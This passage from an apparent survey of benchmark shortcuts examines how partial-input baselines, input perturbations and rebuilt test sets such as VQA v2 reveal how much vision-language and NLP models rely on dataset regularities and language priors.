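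Cirik and colleagues point out that the network without the phrase did better with two guesses (73.1%) than the full network did with one (70.5%). This comparison favours the network without the phrase, since a second guess adds 20 points even to a random ranking. With two guesses, the full network scored 92.6%, so the network without the phrase missed the target nearly four times as often. Allowing more guesses also moves all the scores towards 100%, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

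The scores for both sieves partly reflect how Mao and colleagues chose their targets, each of which is one of two to four objects of its type in the picture. Once a model knows the category, two random picks find the target every time if there are two such objects, two times in three if there are three, and half the time if there are four. Recognising the noun is therefore almost enough to produce the sieves' score of 84.2% with two guesses. With one guess, they reached 48.8%, nearly 22 points below the full network. The sieves show that a model can often find the target in RefCOCOg without working out which object of that type the phrase describes, but they don't explain all of the full network's accuracy.

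### Endings without the story

For the Story Cloze Test, two groups independently removed the four-sentence story and kept only the two endings. Both trained their models on the validation set, because the official training corpus contains no wrong endings. Cai and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, to score the right ending above the wrong one. It chose correctly in 72.5% of the test cases, compared with 74.7% for their best network given the story as well.

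Schwartz and colleagues got almost the same result from a much simpler model. Their classifier adds up weighted features of a single ending: its length, its short word sequences and its four-character strings. When it labelled each ending separately as right or wrong, it was correct 64.5% of the time. In the test, exactly one of the two endings is right, so when the classifier gave both the same label, the researchers reversed the less confident one. This raised accuracy to 72.4%. Adding information from the story raised it to 75.2%, a record at the time.

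Accuracy was 2.2 points higher with the story in one case and 2.8 points higher in the other. The test set has 1,871 stories, so these gaps amount to about 41 and 52 stories. The limited size of the test set alone gives each score a standard error of about one point. It is hard to tell from these results whether the story helped a little or hardly at all.

The best of the single rules described earlier, choosing the more positive ending, is right in 58.7% of cases, well below 72%. Cai and colleagues compared their network's scores for the endings with some of these rules and found weak correlations, 0.21 for sentiment and 0.05 for length. The network must have been combining many small cues or using some that nobody had identified.

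Schwartz and colleagues' results suggest that much of this was style. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in their word sequences with grammatical labels, which removes most of the content. A classifier given only these sequences still labelled 61.2% of single endings correctly, compared with 64.5% for the full set of features and 50% for chance.

A model trained only on the official corpus has had no chance to learn how the workers wrote wrong endings. Schwartz and colleagues trained a language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, on that corpus. Choosing the ending that was more probable after the story scored only 55%. The trouble is that an ending made of common words is fairly probable after any story. They corrected for this by dividing by the probability of the ending on its own:

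$$\frac{p(\text{ending} \mid \text{story})}{p(\text{ending})}$$

Choosing the ending with the higher ratio scored 67.7%, so the story clearly contains information that a model can use. But the story added little once a classifier had learned the style of the endings.

*A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* reports that its network was more accurate with just the last sentence of the story than with all four. The last sentence and the ending may usually contain enough information to make the right choice. Or the network may have overfit when given all four sentences, because it was trained on the validation set, which has fewer than 2,000 stories.

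### When relying on a prior is an error

A high partial-input score can come from peculiarities of a dataset or from sound knowledge of the world. Cai and colleagues gave 100 pairs of endings, without the stories, to one native English speaker who was familiar with the task. The annotator picked the right ending 78 times, more often than either model. Some pairs needed only everyday knowledge. In one pair, one ending was "the glasses fixed his headaches immediately", and the other had an optometrist handing out comfortable sneakers. A story could make the sneakers the better choice, but Cai and colleagues think such stories are rare in the dataset. A model that prefers the glasses ending has shown some common sense, but not that it can follow a story.

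Bayes' rule makes the earlier example of the banana in deep shadow more precise. Suppose that a model has to decide whether the banana in picture *I* is yellow or green, given the question *Q*:

$$\frac{p(\text{yellow} \mid Q, I)}{p(\text{green} \mid Q, I)} = \frac{p(I \mid \text{yellow}, Q)}{p(I \mid \text{green}, Q)} \times \frac{p(\text{yellow} \mid Q)}{p(\text{green} \mid Q)}$$

The last factor is the language prior, and the one before it is the evidence from the picture. Suppose there are 19 yellow bananas for every green one. If a dark picture fits a green banana five times as well as a yellow one, the odds are still 19 to 5 in favour of yellow, so "yellow" is the best answer. If a clear picture fits green 1,000 times as well, the odds are 1,000 to 19 in favour of green, and a model that still answers "yellow" is giving the evidence too little weight.

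A model can also weigh the evidence properly and still go wrong because its prior doesn't fit the setting where people use it. In the earlier clock tower example, "yes" was the answer to 100 questions and "no" to ten, although only one picture in 100 contained a tower. A model trained on those questions learns prior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a tower, which are correct for the benchmark and raise its score there. If someone then asks it about every picture in the collection, the true odds are 1 to 99, so its prior odds are 990 times too high.

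People have not learned a dataset's answer frequencies, so comparing them with models given the same reduced input roughly indicates which kind of prior the models rely on. On VQA v1, people who guessed from the question alone scored 40.81% and Goyal and colleagues' question-only network scored 48.21%, though they were tested on different portions of the data. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) found a larger relative gap on DAQUAR, an older dataset of questions about pictures. Without the picture, people answered 7.86% of the questions correctly and the best question-only network answered 17.15%, close to the 19.43% scored by the best network that used the picture.

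Part of the networks' advantage in these two tests may be harmless. The answers were free text and had to match the reference answers, so a network that had learned the dataset's most common wording would beat a person who guessed the right thing but phrased it differently. That cannot explain the results on Visual7W, where people and networks choose from the same four options. Without the picture, people scored 36.4% in Chao and colleagues' test and the network scored 58.2%. *Visual7W* itself reports a similar human figure, 35.3%, which rises to 43.9% on "why" questions. Common sense should help most on these questions, such as why the ground is white, with the options snow, sand, stones and concrete. Yet Jabri and colleagues' network scored 64.5% on them, about 20 points more than people. Since the network is unlikely to know more about the world than people do, most of its lead probably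 comes from patterns in the dataset.

In the Story Cloze Test, by contrast, the annotator did slightly better than the models. But similar scores can have different causes. The annotator could reason about optometrists, whereas much of Schwartz and colleagues' classifier used text in which grammatical labels had replaced words like "optometrist". One person's answers to 100 cases are also limited evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 86% for the annotator's accuracy.

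Brown and colleagues define a non-visual shortcut as any pattern, whatever its origin, that makes the picture unnecessary in a test of visual understanding. By this definition, a model takes a shortcut even when it relies on sound knowledge, such as when it answers "How tall is the refrigerator?" from the usual height of refrigerators. The definition is reasonable for measuring vision, though the same answer would be useful to someone who needs the height of an ordinary refrigerator.

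### What a weak baseline leaves open

A low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, partly because the researcher may have chosen a poor model. On Visual7W, Jabri and colleagues' network scored 58.5% from the question and the options when it averaged the word vectors. The score fell to 52.9% when they replaced the averaging with a recurrent network, presumably because the more flexible network overfitted. Someone who had tried only the recurrent network would have underestimated by more than 5 points how well a model can do from the text alone.

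Even a perfect partial-input model would miss a shortcut that depends on both parts of the input, like the earlier one with the camera and the crying child. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* also gives an extreme case, an artificial dataset in natural language inference. The researchers added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and chose the words so that the pair determines the label:

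| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column of the table contains each label once, so a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis learns nothing about the label from its code word. A model given both can look up the label and get every example right without understanding either sentence.

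Real data can contain milder versions of this. On a standard inference dataset, a model that received only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. When the researchers added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, which means the extra word was enough to solve 15% of the examples the first model had failed on. They argue that one noun should be useless to a person, so the gain must come from a regularity in the dataset. That is convincing when the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is about a crying child, but less so when the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, because a train is a plausible toy and the word therefore carries some legitimate information.

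Filtering out examples that partial-input models solve does not guarantee that the remaining examples are hard for other models. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of what happens next in a situation, used wrong answers that had fooled a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger language model that received the full input, then solved the test easily.

### Vision-language models

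Vision-language models are large pretrained models that take images and text and produce text. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL-3-14B, on referring expressions. They replaced every expression with "the one" and asked the models, without retraining them, to draw a box around the object.

| Test set | "The one" | Original phrase |
|---|---|---|
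| RefCOCO | 35.1% and 35.9% | 92.7% and 92.0% |
| RefCOCO+ | 39.4% and 38.0% | 88.9% and 87.6% |
| RefCOCOg | 38.3% and 38.2% | 89.9% and 88.5% |
| Ref-Adv (2026) | 21.4% and 22.8% | 58.3% and 52.3% |

In each pair, the figure for Qwen2.5-VL-72B comes first. On the three older sets, the models found the target more than a third of the time when given a phrase that didn't describe it. On Ref-Adv (2026), which Dong and colleagues built to offer fewer shortcuts, the models did so between a fifth and a quarter of the time. Dong and colleagues conclude that their test set is less affected by bias.

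That is probably right, but the number of distractors accounts for some of the difference. Most pictures in the older sets have only one distractor, so picking an object of the right category at random succeeds half the time on those pictures. Ref-Adv (2026) excludes them by requiring at least three objects of the target's category. It also includes smaller objects, which are harder to box accurately. Without a chance score for each set, it is unclear how much of the fall from about 37% to about 22% comes from removing regularities in which object is the target. The phrase does matter a great deal to these models on every set in the table, since restoring it adds between 29 and 58 points.

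Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tested six open-weight models on questions about images, with and without the image. They collected 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, kept an original question for each, and had a language model write four harder questions about the same image. The models scored between 1% and 9% without the images. With the images, they scored between 40% and 69% on the original questions.

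These text-only scores are much lower than those on VQA v1, and the answers are evidently hard to guess without training on the dataset. The test does not quite support the conclusion of Singla and colleagues that the questions cannot be answered from the text alone. Unlike the question-only networks of 2016, the models had no chance to learn which answers are common in the dataset. The answers were also open-ended, so random guessing would not score 25%, as it would on a test with four options, and a model that declined to guess would have scored nothing. The low scores also do not show that the models ignore their priors when they have the image. The researchers did not run the test on proprietary models because of the cost.

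Brown and colleagues propose a way to measure what a model could learn from a benchmark without the images, even if the benchmark has no training set. They divide the test set into five parts, train a language model on the questions, options and answers of four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once. They call this training on the test set, although no question is scored by a model that has trained on it. They also score the language model before this training, to separate its prior knowledge from what it learned from the benchmark.

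| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (visual perception) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (questions selected to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The model gained 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, the two benchmarks with template questions. Keeping all the questions about a scene in the same part of the test set reduced the VSI-Bench gain only to 17.0, so little of that gain seems to come from having questions about the same scene in different parts.

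On MMMU, training produced almost no gain by this measure, which averages the probability that the model gives to the right option. Counting correct choices instead gives a gain of 5.4 points. Yet GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to what it had learned in pretraining. A small gain from training therefore does not show that a benchmark needs its images. They also treat the gain as only a lower limit on what a stronger text-only model might learn.

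An ordinary test without images would not have revealed the problem with VSI-Bench. Before training, the language model scored 25.5 on its multiple-choice questions, about the same as on MMStar. Training raised the model's score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. The low text-only scores that Singla and colleagues report could hide a similar difference.

To see how much a vision-language model learns from ordinary training data with the same regularities as VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from other scenes with the benchmark's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, without it.

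## Changing the input of the full model

Partial-input baselines give only indirect evidence of how a full model works. A more direct test is to give the full model every kind of input the task involves, change one aspect of that input, such as word order, and compare the model's outputs before and after the change.

Some researchers change the input only at test time, without retraining the model. If a change should alter the answer but the model's answer stays the same, the model was not using the changed part properly on that example. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the unfamiliarity of the input may itself have caused the errors.

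Other researchers also alter the training examples and train the model again. This avoids that problem but produces a new model, and a high score shows only that the remaining information is enough for that model. A network retrained on shuffled phrases might do as well as the original even if the original relied heavily on word order.

### Partial questions and repeated answers

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) ran test-time experiments on three networks trained on VQA v1. One was a basic network. The other two, including the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, used attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the image more weight than others. In the first experiment, they gave each network the image and the first few words of the question, then added words until the question was complete. In the second, they took the 263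 questions that occur with at least 25 different images and checked how often a network repeated an answer across a question's images.

| | Basic network | Network with attention | Challenge winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA score with the full input | 54.13 | 57.02 | 60.36 |
| Questions with the final answer already in place at the halfway point | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Share of the full score reached with half the question | 68% | 74% | 67% |
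| Questions with the same answer for at least half the images | 56% | 42% | 40% |

Settling on an answer early is not always a mistake, although Agrawal, Batra and Parikh describe the networks as jumping to conclusions. Given the first word of "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the basic network answered "umbrellas". After the fourth word it answered "grass", which was correct, and it did not change its answer again. The last five words would matter only if the picture showed several surfaces. The table also shows that the second half of the question changed more than half of the answers and raised the scores considerably. The results for yes/no questions are more suspicious, because the network with attention scored as high after the first few words as with the whole question, as one would expect if it relied on the link between opening words and answers.

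The repeated answers are also ambiguous, because the correct answer may repeat too. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow on it, so a network that always answers "snow" is right every time. To check whether repetition lowered accuracy, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh looked at the questions for which a network gave the same answer for 50% to 55% of the images. The Challenge winner scored 73 on them, well above its overall 60.36, and the other two networks also scored slightly above their averages. A fairer test of whether a network uses the picture would count repeated answers only where the correct answer changes.

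In their third analysis, they examined which test examples the networks got wrong, without changing the input. For each test example, they found the most similar training examples, measured by the network's internal representation of the picture and question. Accuracy fell as the distance to these neighbours grew, with a correlation of −0.41 for the basic network and −0.42 for the one with attention. For the winner it was −0.14, which was not significant. The correlations were stronger, between −0.47 and −0.62, when they measured how far the correct answer was from the answers to the neighbouring training questions. For example, the basic network failed on a question about green safety cones when the cones in the nearest training examples were orange. These results would be expected if the networks reused answers from similar questions. But unusual answers may also be harder to get right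 for other reasons, so the correlations are weaker evidence than a controlled change to the input.

### Changing the wording of a question

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, made more drastic changes to the questions. They used the network from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* without retraining it. Its accuracy on VQA v1 was 61.1%. To find out which words it relied on, they used integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from an empty question to the real one and adds up each word's effect on the probability of the answer. The most influential words were often generic, such as "what", "many" and "there".

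When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. This is less striking given that it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with empty questions, which is an accuracy of about 27%. They conclude that the network relied largely on the image. But always answering "yes" also scores about 27% on VQA v1, so the network could have reached this figure without using the image.

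They also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The network kept its answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so it clearly paid little attention to whether the question made sense. However, a question about the colour of a tweet has no correct answer in a photograph of a dog, and the network had to choose from a fixed list of 3,000 answers. Keeping the dog's colour is not obviously worse than any other choice. Replacing the subject with another object in the picture would have been a better test, because the correct answer would often have changed.

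In their most convincing experiment, they put a few words in front of each question that left its meaning and its correct answer unchanged.

| Words added before the question | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | |
| "answer this" | 55.7% | 5.4 points |
| "tell me" | 51.3% | 9.8 points |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% | 11.3 points |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% | 25.6 points |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% | 28.6 points |
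| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% | 29.4 points |

The first three additions serve as a control. All six are unlike ordinary VQA questions, but the last three contain words that the network relied on, and they harmed its performance far more. Length does not explain the difference, since "answer this for me" and "in not many words" both have four words. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the network uses generic words to decide what type of answer to give. For example, "many" usually comes just before something to be counted, so it might lead the network to answer with a number even when it refers to the length of the reply. That would be a shortcut, because the rule fails when the word is used differently.

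Singla and colleagues also wanted to test how wording affects current models, so they compared the original question about each of their 540 images with four new ones. A language model wrote each new question from different material. A second language model rated the questions' difficulty and their similarity to the originals, and human reviewers corrected the reference answers. The last column below shows the average accuracy of the eleven vision-language models that answered the questions with the image.

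| Source of the question | Similarity to the original (1–5) | Difficulty (1–5) | Answers corrected | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | | 2.50 | | 56.9% |
| Original question and a dialogue about the image | 3.16 | 3.77 | 11.9% | 44.8% |
| Smaller questions about the image | 2.83 | 3.64 | 11.7% | 40.6% |
| Original question, rewritten to be harder | 1.86 | 3.76 | 21.9% | 33.0% |
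| Image alone | 1.31 | 4.07 | 42.8% | 25.0% |

All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open-weight model, fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. The new questions differ from the originals in more than phrasing, since they ask about different things, have different answers and are harder. The high rate of corrections suggests that even the model that wrote the last set often could not answer its own questions. Singla and colleagues describe phrasing as the variable they controlled, because the images stayed the same, but they call the drop in accuracy only suggestive.

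Difficulty explains one comparison in the table less well. The questions built from a dialogue and the rewritten originals have almost the same difficulty rating, yet accuracy is 12 points higher on the dialogue questions, which are closer to the originals. The models may do better on the style of established benchmarks, or a single language model's ratings may be too coarse to capture the real difference. Adding words that leave the answer unchanged, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

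### Shuffled and shortened phrases

Cirik and colleagues tested whether models for referring expression recognition use the relations that a phrase describes or only recognise its individual words. Relations matter because "the cup on the saucer" and "the saucer under the cup" mention the same objects but refer to different ones. The study used two leading networks, both designed to model relations between objects. One splits a phrase into a subject, a relation and a second object, and the other scores pairs of objects. The researchers altered every phrase in the training and test sets of RefCOCOg and retrained both networks from scratch.

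| Phrase | Subject-relation network | Object-pair network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| Words shuffled | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| Nouns only | 64.2% | 59.7% |
| Adjectives only | 58.5% | 53.3% |

Shuffling the words lowered the first network's score by 3.0 points and the second's by 5.4. Removing the verbs and prepositions, which express most relations, lowered the scores even less. When retrained without any phrase, the first network scored 41.1%, about 29 points lower than with the phrase, so it kept nearly all of the gain from the phrase when the words were shuffled.

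Cirik and colleagues conclude that the networks do not depend strongly on syntax. The experiment shows only that a network can score nearly as high on RefCOCOg without word order, and the networks trained on normal phrases may still have used it. The shortened phrases also keep some information about relations. In "the man next to the dog", for example, "man" and "dog" remain in their original order, and English speakers usually name the target first.

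A small loss could also mean that the dataset seldom requires word order. Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words Aren't Enough, Their Order Matters*, tested this by giving people the shuffled phrases. Five Mechanical Turk workers saw each picture from the RefCOCOg test set and chose the box that the shuffled phrase seemed to describe, from an average of 8.2 boxes per picture. A majority of the five chose the correct box in 83.7% of cases. Some phrases, such as "Bus", are a single word, and others contain a word that fits only one object in the picture.

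If people can usually find the target without word order, the retraining experiment does not necessarily show that the networks lack something the test requires. Shuffling did lower people's accuracy by roughly 11 to 14 points, from between 95% and 98% in smaller samples with the phrases intact. The networks' accuracy fell less, but it was much lower to begin with, and they may already have been failing on the phrases where order matters.

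Akula and colleagues conclude that 83.7% of the test set does not require reasoning about linguistic structure, and use the result to separate easy phrases from hard ones. That figure may be somewhat too high. A person who reads "table dog the under the" can guess that the dog is under the table, because the reverse is unlikely. The person doesn't need the word order, but still has to work out how the dog and the table are related.

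Dong and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on two vision-language models from 2025 without retraining them. They also tested whether the models needed every part of a phrase. A language model listed the descriptors in each phrase, such as a colour or a position, and rewrote the phrase without one of them, chosen at random. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B were as follows.

| Test set | Original accuracy | Loss from shuffling | As a share of the original | Loss from one deletion | As a share of the original |
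|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 92.7% | 9.9 points | 11% | 4.7 points | 5% |
| RefCOCO+ | 88.9% | 10.7 points | 12% | 5.3 points | 6% |
| RefCOCOg | 89.9% | 14.6 points | 16% | 4.6 points | 5% |
| Ref-Adv (2026) | 58.3% | 16.8 points | 29% | 6.4 points | 11% |

On RefCOCOg, shuffling the words reduced the model's accuracy about as much as it reduced people's in the study by Akula and colleagues. The tests differed, since people chose among ready-made boxes and the model had to draw its own. Still, the result gives no reason to think that the model neglects word order on RefCOCOg.

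Dong and colleagues argue that Ref-Adv (2026) requires more understanding of the text than the older sets. Shuffling the words provides only weak evidence for this when the loss is measured in percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost only 2.2 points more on Ref-Adv (2026) than on RefCOCOg, and InternVL-3-14B lost practically the same on both, 13.7 and 13.6. Relative loss is a better measure, because a model cannot lose an example that it already gets wrong. For both models, the relative loss was nearly twice as large on Ref-Adv (2026) as on RefCOCOg. The contrast remains after subtracting the accuracy that each model reached when "the one" replaced the phrase. Shuffling then removed about 46% of the accuracy that the phrase added on Ref-Adv (2026), compared with 27% to 28% on RefCOCOg. Part of this difference may be due to length, because phrases average 11.5 words in Ref-Adv (2026) and 8.4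 in RefCOCOg, and a longer phrase is harder to reassemble.

The deletion test is less convincing. Dong and colleagues composed the phrases in Ref-Adv (2026) to contain only what is needed to identify the target, and every picture includes a similar object that fits part of the phrase. If they succeeded, deleting a descriptor should leave at least two objects that fit, and a guess would be right at most half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B still scored 51.9%, so either some of the deleted descriptors were unnecessary or the model had other clues to the target. It scored only 58.3% with the full phrase, so it may not have made much use of the descriptor in the first place. The results therefore only weakly support the claim that Ref-Adv (2026) has far fewer shortcuts of this kind.

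### Removing the interaction between text and image

Shuffling and deletion each test one feature of the input. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, propose a more general test of whether a model combines the text with the image or merely adds up separate clues from the two. They call a model additive if its score for an answer is the sum of a part that depends only on the text *t* and a part that depends only on the image *v*:

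$$f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

In such a model, a picture of a dog raises or lowers the score for "yes" by the same amount whatever the question is. The model therefore cannot use what the picture shows to answer "yes" to "Is there a dog?" and "no" to "Is there a cat?"

Hessel and Lee's method, called empirical multimodally-additive projection, takes a trained model and finds the additive scores closest to its own. The researcher runs the model on every combination of the *N* texts and *N* images in a test set, including pairs that do not belong together. The new score for an original pair is the average for its text, plus the average for its image, minus the overall average:

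$$\hat f(t_i,v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k)$$

Hessel and Lee prove that these are the best additive scores in the sense of least squared error over all the combinations.

Suppose that a model answers two questions about two pictures, and that a positive score means "yes":

| | Picture of a dog | Picture of a cat | Average |
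|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a dog?" | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| "Is there a cat?" | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The full model's four answers are all correct. For the dog question and the dog picture, the additive score is 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The same calculation gives 2 for the dog question with the cat picture, and −1 for the cat question with either picture. The additive version therefore always answers "yes" about dogs and "no" about cats, and gets two of the four right. It keeps only the model's language prior here, because neither picture favours "yes" or "no" on its own.

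Hessel and Lee applied the method to LXMERT, a network pretrained on images and text. On VQA v2, the 2017 version of the dataset, its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. On GQA, a dataset of questions about objects and their relations, it fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4% on VQA v2 and 18.1% on GQA. LXMERT clearly combined the question with the image on these datasets, and without that combination it scored about the same as models that received only text.

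The method gave a different result on seven tasks that used social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On six of them, removing all interaction between text and image made essentially no difference, even though more flexible models had often beaten a simple additive one. Without the projection, a researcher might have attributed that advantage to an ability to relate text and images. Outperforming a simpler model is therefore poor evidence of how a model works.

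The method measures how much of the accuracy requires interaction between the two inputs, whatever kind of interaction that is. The fall on VQA v2 therefore does not establish that LXMERT follows the intended rule, because the projection would also remove a shortcut that depends on both inputs, like the one with the camera and the crying child. The 40.5% also does not measure how often the full model answers from priors, because the full model may reach the same answers by using the image properly.

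### Dividing an answer among its inputs

The additive projection gives one result for a whole test set. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, can divide the responsibility for a single answer among the parts of the input. The parts act as players who join a team one at a time. Each player's Shapley value is the average change in the team's result when that player joins, taken over all possible orders of joining:

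$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-v(B_{\pi,i})\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of players, $\pi$ runs over the *N*! orders in which they can join, $B_{\pi,i}$ is the group already present when player *i* joins, and *v* gives a group's result.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, use pieces of the question and regions of the image as the players. As the result, they measure how far a group moves the model towards the answer that it would give from the text alone:

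$$v(S) = \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_\emptyset) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The three distributions are the model's answer probabilities when it gets only the text, when all the players are hidden, and when only the group *S* is visible. A positive value means the group moves the model towards its text-only answer.

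For a question about a green banana, a simplified game might have just two players, the question and the picture. Suppose that the question alone has a value of 0.8, the picture alone −0.6, and both together −1.0. If the question joins first, it contributes 0.8 and the picture then contributes −1.8. If the picture joins first, it contributes −0.6 and the question −0.4. The averages are 0.2 for the question and −1.2 for the picture, so the picture pulls the model strongly away from "yellow". Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine the mean value of the text players and the mean value of the image players into a score for language prior bias:

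$$\text{LPB} = \bar\phi_{\text{text}} - \left[\ln\left(1+e^{-\bar\phi_{\text{image}}}\right) - \ln 2\right]$$

The score in the example is about −0.57, and a lower score means less reliance on the prior. Calculating the values exactly is impossible in practice with many players, because 20 players can form more than a million groups. The researchers therefore trained a small network to estimate the values from the model's internal state. Its scores correlated at about 0.99 with those from a much slower sampling method.

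In VLind-Bench-LP, a model has to judge statements about pictures that contradict common sense. Across the nine vision-language models tested, accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest bias scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher bias score than a randomly chosen right answer 83.5% of the time.

This relationship arises partly because the test's pictures contradict common sense. The answer that the text suggests is therefore usually wrong, so a high score for closeness to that answer predicts errors. On more ordinary questions, that answer is often right. The corresponding figure for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, was 64.0% on yes/no questions from VQA v2 and 63.1% on a benchmark about which objects are present, where 50% would mean the score is uninformative. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected the weaker result, since many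 errors on those datasets have other causes. They also point out that a high score can be appropriate, for example on a question about which colour people associate with stop signs.

Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, argue that comparing inputs with outputs cannot reveal where in a model the image takes effect. They ran ten vision-language models with and without the image and compared the internal representations at each layer, or stage of processing. They then grouped the questions by whether removing the image changed the model's answer. In the early layers, removing the image changed the representations by about the same amount in both groups. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the groups began to diverge at around layers 18 to 20 on each of the three datasets they examined most closely. Some divergence is inevitable, because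 the last layers determine the answer and the questions were grouped by whether the answer changed. But the divergence began at nearly the same depth on different datasets, so the point at which the image starts to affect the answer seems to depend more on the model than on the questions.

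## Test sets rebuilt so that the regularity stops helping

Instead of changing a model's input, researchers can change which examples it has to answer. If a regularity holds less often in the new test set, a model that relies on it should lose accuracy. Let *s* be the share of test examples on which the regularity gives the right answer, $a_1$ the model's accuracy on those examples, and $a_0$ its accuracy on the rest:

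$$\text{acc} = s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_0$$

If a new test set lowers the share of examples where the regularity holds from $s$ to $s'$ and changes nothing else, accuracy falls by $(s-s')(a_1-a_0)$, where $a_1$ is the model's accuracy when the regularity holds and $a_0$ its accuracy when it fails. For example, a model with $a_1 = 90\%$ and $a_0 = 40\%$ scores 80% when the regularity holds in 80% of the examples, 65% when it holds in half of them, and 40% when it holds in none. A model that is equally accurate on both kinds of example gets the same score on both test sets.

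A new test set usually changes more than the regularity, and its examples may simply be harder. It therefore helps to know whether people also do worse on the new set and whether any models keep their accuracy.

### Paired pictures in VQA v2

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by finding a second picture for most of the questions in VQA v1. They showed a worker the question, its answer and the 24 pictures most similar to the original one. The worker had to choose a picture for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", for instance, the new picture had to contain a woman. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new picture, and their most common reply became the answer for that picture.

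For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable picture. Often the object the question asked about was too small to appear in the similar pictures, or a different answer was rare, as with the colour of a banana. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer was the same as before.

If every question had two pictures with different answers, a model that sees only the question could get at most half of the examples right. The limit is about 60% because some questions have only one picture and some pairs have the same answer for both pictures. Of every 100 original questions, 78 have a second picture, which makes 178 examples. At best, the model could get the 22 unpaired questions right, both examples in the seven or so pairs with the same answer, and one example in each of the other 71 pairs, for a total of 107.

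Goyal and colleagues tested several models before and after training them on the new data. The third column below shows results for models trained on half of the VQA v2 training set, which keeps the amount of training data about the same as in the whole VQA v1 training set.

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
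|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question-only network | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Basic network with the picture | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Network with attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

The winner lost 6.1 points and the question-only network lost 6.8. These figures understate the effect because about 121,000 of the 214,000 examples in the new test data still use the original pictures. By subtraction, the winner scored only about 46 on the added pictures, and the question-only network about 32.

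Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the new examples are also visually harder, because the two pictures in a pair look alike to a neural network. That similarity cannot explain why accuracy fell for the question-only network, which receives no pictures. The networks that receive pictures lost about the same amount, between 6.1 and 6.8 points. If the similarity had mattered a great deal, they would probably have lost more than the question-only network. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because a model that relies less on language priors would also lose less accuracy when those priors weaken.

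Scores fell most where the priors had been strongest. The winner's score fell from 81.2 to 70.4 on yes/no questions, but only from 51.2 to 47.9 on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number.

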